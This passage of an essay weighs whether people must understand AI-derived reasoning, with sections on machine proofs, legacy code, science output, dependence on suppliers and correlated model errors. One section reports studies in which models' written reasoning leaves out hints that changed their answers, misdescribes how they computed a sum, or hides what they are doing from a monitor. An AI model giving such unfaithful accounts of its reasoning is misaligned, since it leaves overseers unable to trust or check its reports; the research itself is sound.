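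Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, ranks proofs by how much of them a person has followed. A proof made with AI can still rank high. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, for example, worked on the Navier–Stokes problem with machine help, and Buckmaster could explain their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. But Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that no one could read in a lifetime, because training rewards proofs that pass a proof checker, whether or not people can read them.

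There is some evidence that training can make a model's reasoning harder or easier for people to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics problems in "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (2024). When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. When they also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify, the solutions became easier for people to check but somewhat less accurate. It is unclear whether this method would work for a 166-page proof.

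Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, agrees with Thurston about the aim but is much more hopeful than Gamburd. He calls OpenAI's mass release hostile, but he would welcome machine proofs as raw material for extracting the main ideas and developing them into a theory. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula with roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained when such formulas exist, and it was his theory that transformed algebra. Klainerman's own proof about black holes is 2,000 pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one. His proof, like the classification of finite simple groups, shows that people can also write proofs that hardly anyone reads.

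Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would surpass people at mathematics, including finding conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman considers this prediction irresponsible. If Tsimerman is right, machines might supply the explanations as well as the proofs, which would greatly strengthen the library argument. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) instead predicts that human insight and choice of problems will gain value as machines take over routine work.

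More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the rush to solve famous problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But the article also quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human with OpenAI's result on the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal. Both can be right, because a brilliant result may still leave everyone unable to explain why it holds.

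### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Outside mathematics, people usually have no formal proof to check, so they depend more on a model's written account of its own reasoning. Researchers call such an account faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happened inside one of the company's models when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

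Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They reported in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025) that when a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning usually left the hint out. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

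Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and then, separately, the reverse. Some models answered yes both times and gave a plausible reason for each answer. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned in writing first. Also encouragingly, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task was too hard for models to do without writing out their reasoning, they needed a lot of help to hide what they were doing. All these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may give more faithful or less faithful accounts of their reasoning.

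How much this matters depends on whether people can check the explanation for themselves. Carrying the 1 is a good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95, even if the model got there another way. A town likewise needs a good reason for its wall, but it doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. The danger is in questions where a clever writer could defend several answers. If the adviser mentions that money is tight, the model might recommend a smaller margin and justify it entirely in terms of waves and sinking ground. Each sentence could be defensible, but the council would still want to know that the model would have produced an equally fluent case for a larger margin if the adviser had mentioned a recent flood.

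OpenAI has published some of its models' accounts of their own work. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's promise to provide a narration of the model's thinking for each of ten results. The October release also included summaries of the reasoning for ten of its 372 families. These may well help a mathematician find the main idea, but they are abridged, and a Lean check of the theorem does not verify them.

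### Asking a machine about old code

The library argument is stronger for old programs, which many offices use but cannot explain. In "Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization" (2024), Colin Diggs and colleagues at MITRE, an American research organisation, had language models write comments for mainframe assembly code and for code in MUMPS, a 1960s language that hospitals still use. Most of the comments were accurate, complete and useful, although the assembly code was harder for the models. None of the automatic scores the researchers tried reliably showed which comments were good, so people had to read them.

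Morgan Stanley uses a similar tool on a much larger scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the tool had turned nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions that year. The bank said this had saved its programmers 280,000 hours. The hours saved don't measure the descriptions' accuracy, but programmers can test a description by writing new code from it and comparing the results with the old program's.

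A model that reads an old program can mostly recover what the program does, and less often why. It could tell a tax office within minutes that its program rounds each source of income separately. It could also search the statutes and might find the one that requires this. But suppose a programmer chose this rounding in 1974 because he ran out of space on a punched card, and never wrote the reason down. No model could find that reason in the files, however intelligent. It could only offer the punched card as one guess among several. The office might be better off leaving the question open than accepting the most plausible guess as fact.

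### More papers and less understanding

Science starts partly from observations, which a model cannot derive. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a further problem in "Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research" (2024). They warn that AI could lead researchers to "produce more but understand less" without noticing.

Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it well, much as Rozenblit and Keil's students thought they understood zips. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI. And they may think an AI system is objective although it reflects the data and choices of the people who made it. Messeri and Crockett compare the result to growing a single crop, which is efficient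 but vulnerable to pests. They base their argument on psychology and the history of science, and did not measure any laboratory's understanding.

Later studies partly support them. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million research papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. The range of topics scientists studied was 4.63% narrower with AI, and they engaged less with one another's work. However, much of the data predates language models, and scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway. As Heidari and Mohseni point out, future systems could also be designed to vary their assumptions and methods.

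Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that scientists who seemed to write with language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complicated prose had previously been a modest sign of a better paper, but among these papers it was a sign of a worse one, which fits Messeri and Crockett's warning. Yet these scientists also cited more varied work, including more books and lesser-known papers. This suggests that AI had broadened what they came across, though it is less clear whether they read it.

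Neither study measured understanding, which would require testing scientists on their own results. A small chess experiment came closer. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play better than any human, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and then did better on new positions of the same kind. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from practice. Still, it suggests that people can sometimes learn what a machine has discovered, at least if they are already among the world's best in the subject.

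That condition is the main weakness of step 3. A machine's explanations, like the books in a library, are useful only to people who can understand them. The machine can also teach more flexibly than a book, so a person who starts with little knowledge may catch up. But she needs time and a reason to learn, and both tend to disappear when the machine's answers are usually right.

### When many people depend on one machine

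People can keep a book they own, but most people who use a language model send their questions to a company's computers, and the company can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users for much of the day after a routine update disconnected some of OpenAI's computers from the network. In November that year, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, so an office that paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both.

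Such outages last hours, and the flood wall can wait that long. A longer test came in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians were using tools to get round the block, so the recovery does not show that the programmers could manage without AI. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so they had presumably not forgotten much.

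Suppliers also decide what outsiders may read. In late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee sensibly wanted to be convinced first that the proof was correct, but until it publishes the proof, almost nobody can read the reasoning.

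Shared errors could be a more serious problem than outages. Suppose 100 towns each ask their own engineer about a flood wall, and each engineer has a 5% chance of misjudging the margin. About five towns will get it wrong, and they may notice when they compare plans with their neighbours. Now suppose all 100 ask the same AI system, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge every margin. The average number of errors falls from five to one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 walls are too low. In that case, comparing plans would not reveal the error, because every plan would contain it.

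Using several companies' models helps less than it seems to, because the models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

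Some developers publish their models' weights, so a government could keep a copy of one of these models and run it on its own computers. This would mostly protect it against outages and against the developer withdrawing the model. It would help much less with shared errors, because the copy would make the same mistakes. To catch those, a town needs somebody who can work out a margin by another method.

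### If the machine's reasoning were perfect

If all four steps held, the machine would derive everything correctly, explain it truthfully in words any interested person can follow, and never fail. Nobody would then need to be able to rebuild the reasoning to get a good wall, so premise 6 would be false in the case of the wall.

Even if a machine were perfect, somebody would have to know that it was. Heidari and Mohseni argue that people cannot confirm this with checks that rely entirely on the systems they are checking, so some people need to understand the work until there is an independent way to confirm it. They concede that this reason would be weaker if researchers had verifiably solved the problem.

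People would still have to choose the aims, because no calculation settles how much flood risk the town should accept. One objection is that a perfect machine would also identify what the townspeople value and could choose for them, perhaps better than a council that seldom asks them. Heidari and Mohseni reply that people partly form their values by deliberating together. They compare the machine's choice to a perfect election forecast, which would not give the predicted winner any right to govern until people had voted.

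I think the reply is strongest for choices in which people really do change their minds during the argument.

Many choices are not like that. For example, a town could reasonably let a machine pick the colour of the handrail. It could even vote to follow the machine's advice about the wall, as long as it could later vote to stop. To vote sensibly, its citizens would need to understand what risk they were accepting and what they were paying to avoid it, but not how to fit a curve to river levels.

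People would also have to answer for the decision. Heidari and Mohseni note that current AI systems have no reputation at stake and that a community cannot sanction them as it sanctions its members, though it can hold their developers to account. If the river comes over the wall, a family can demand to know why the council accepted a 1% risk. The machine could list good reasons for accepting it, but the family wants to know which reasons the council considered and whether it would make the same choice again.
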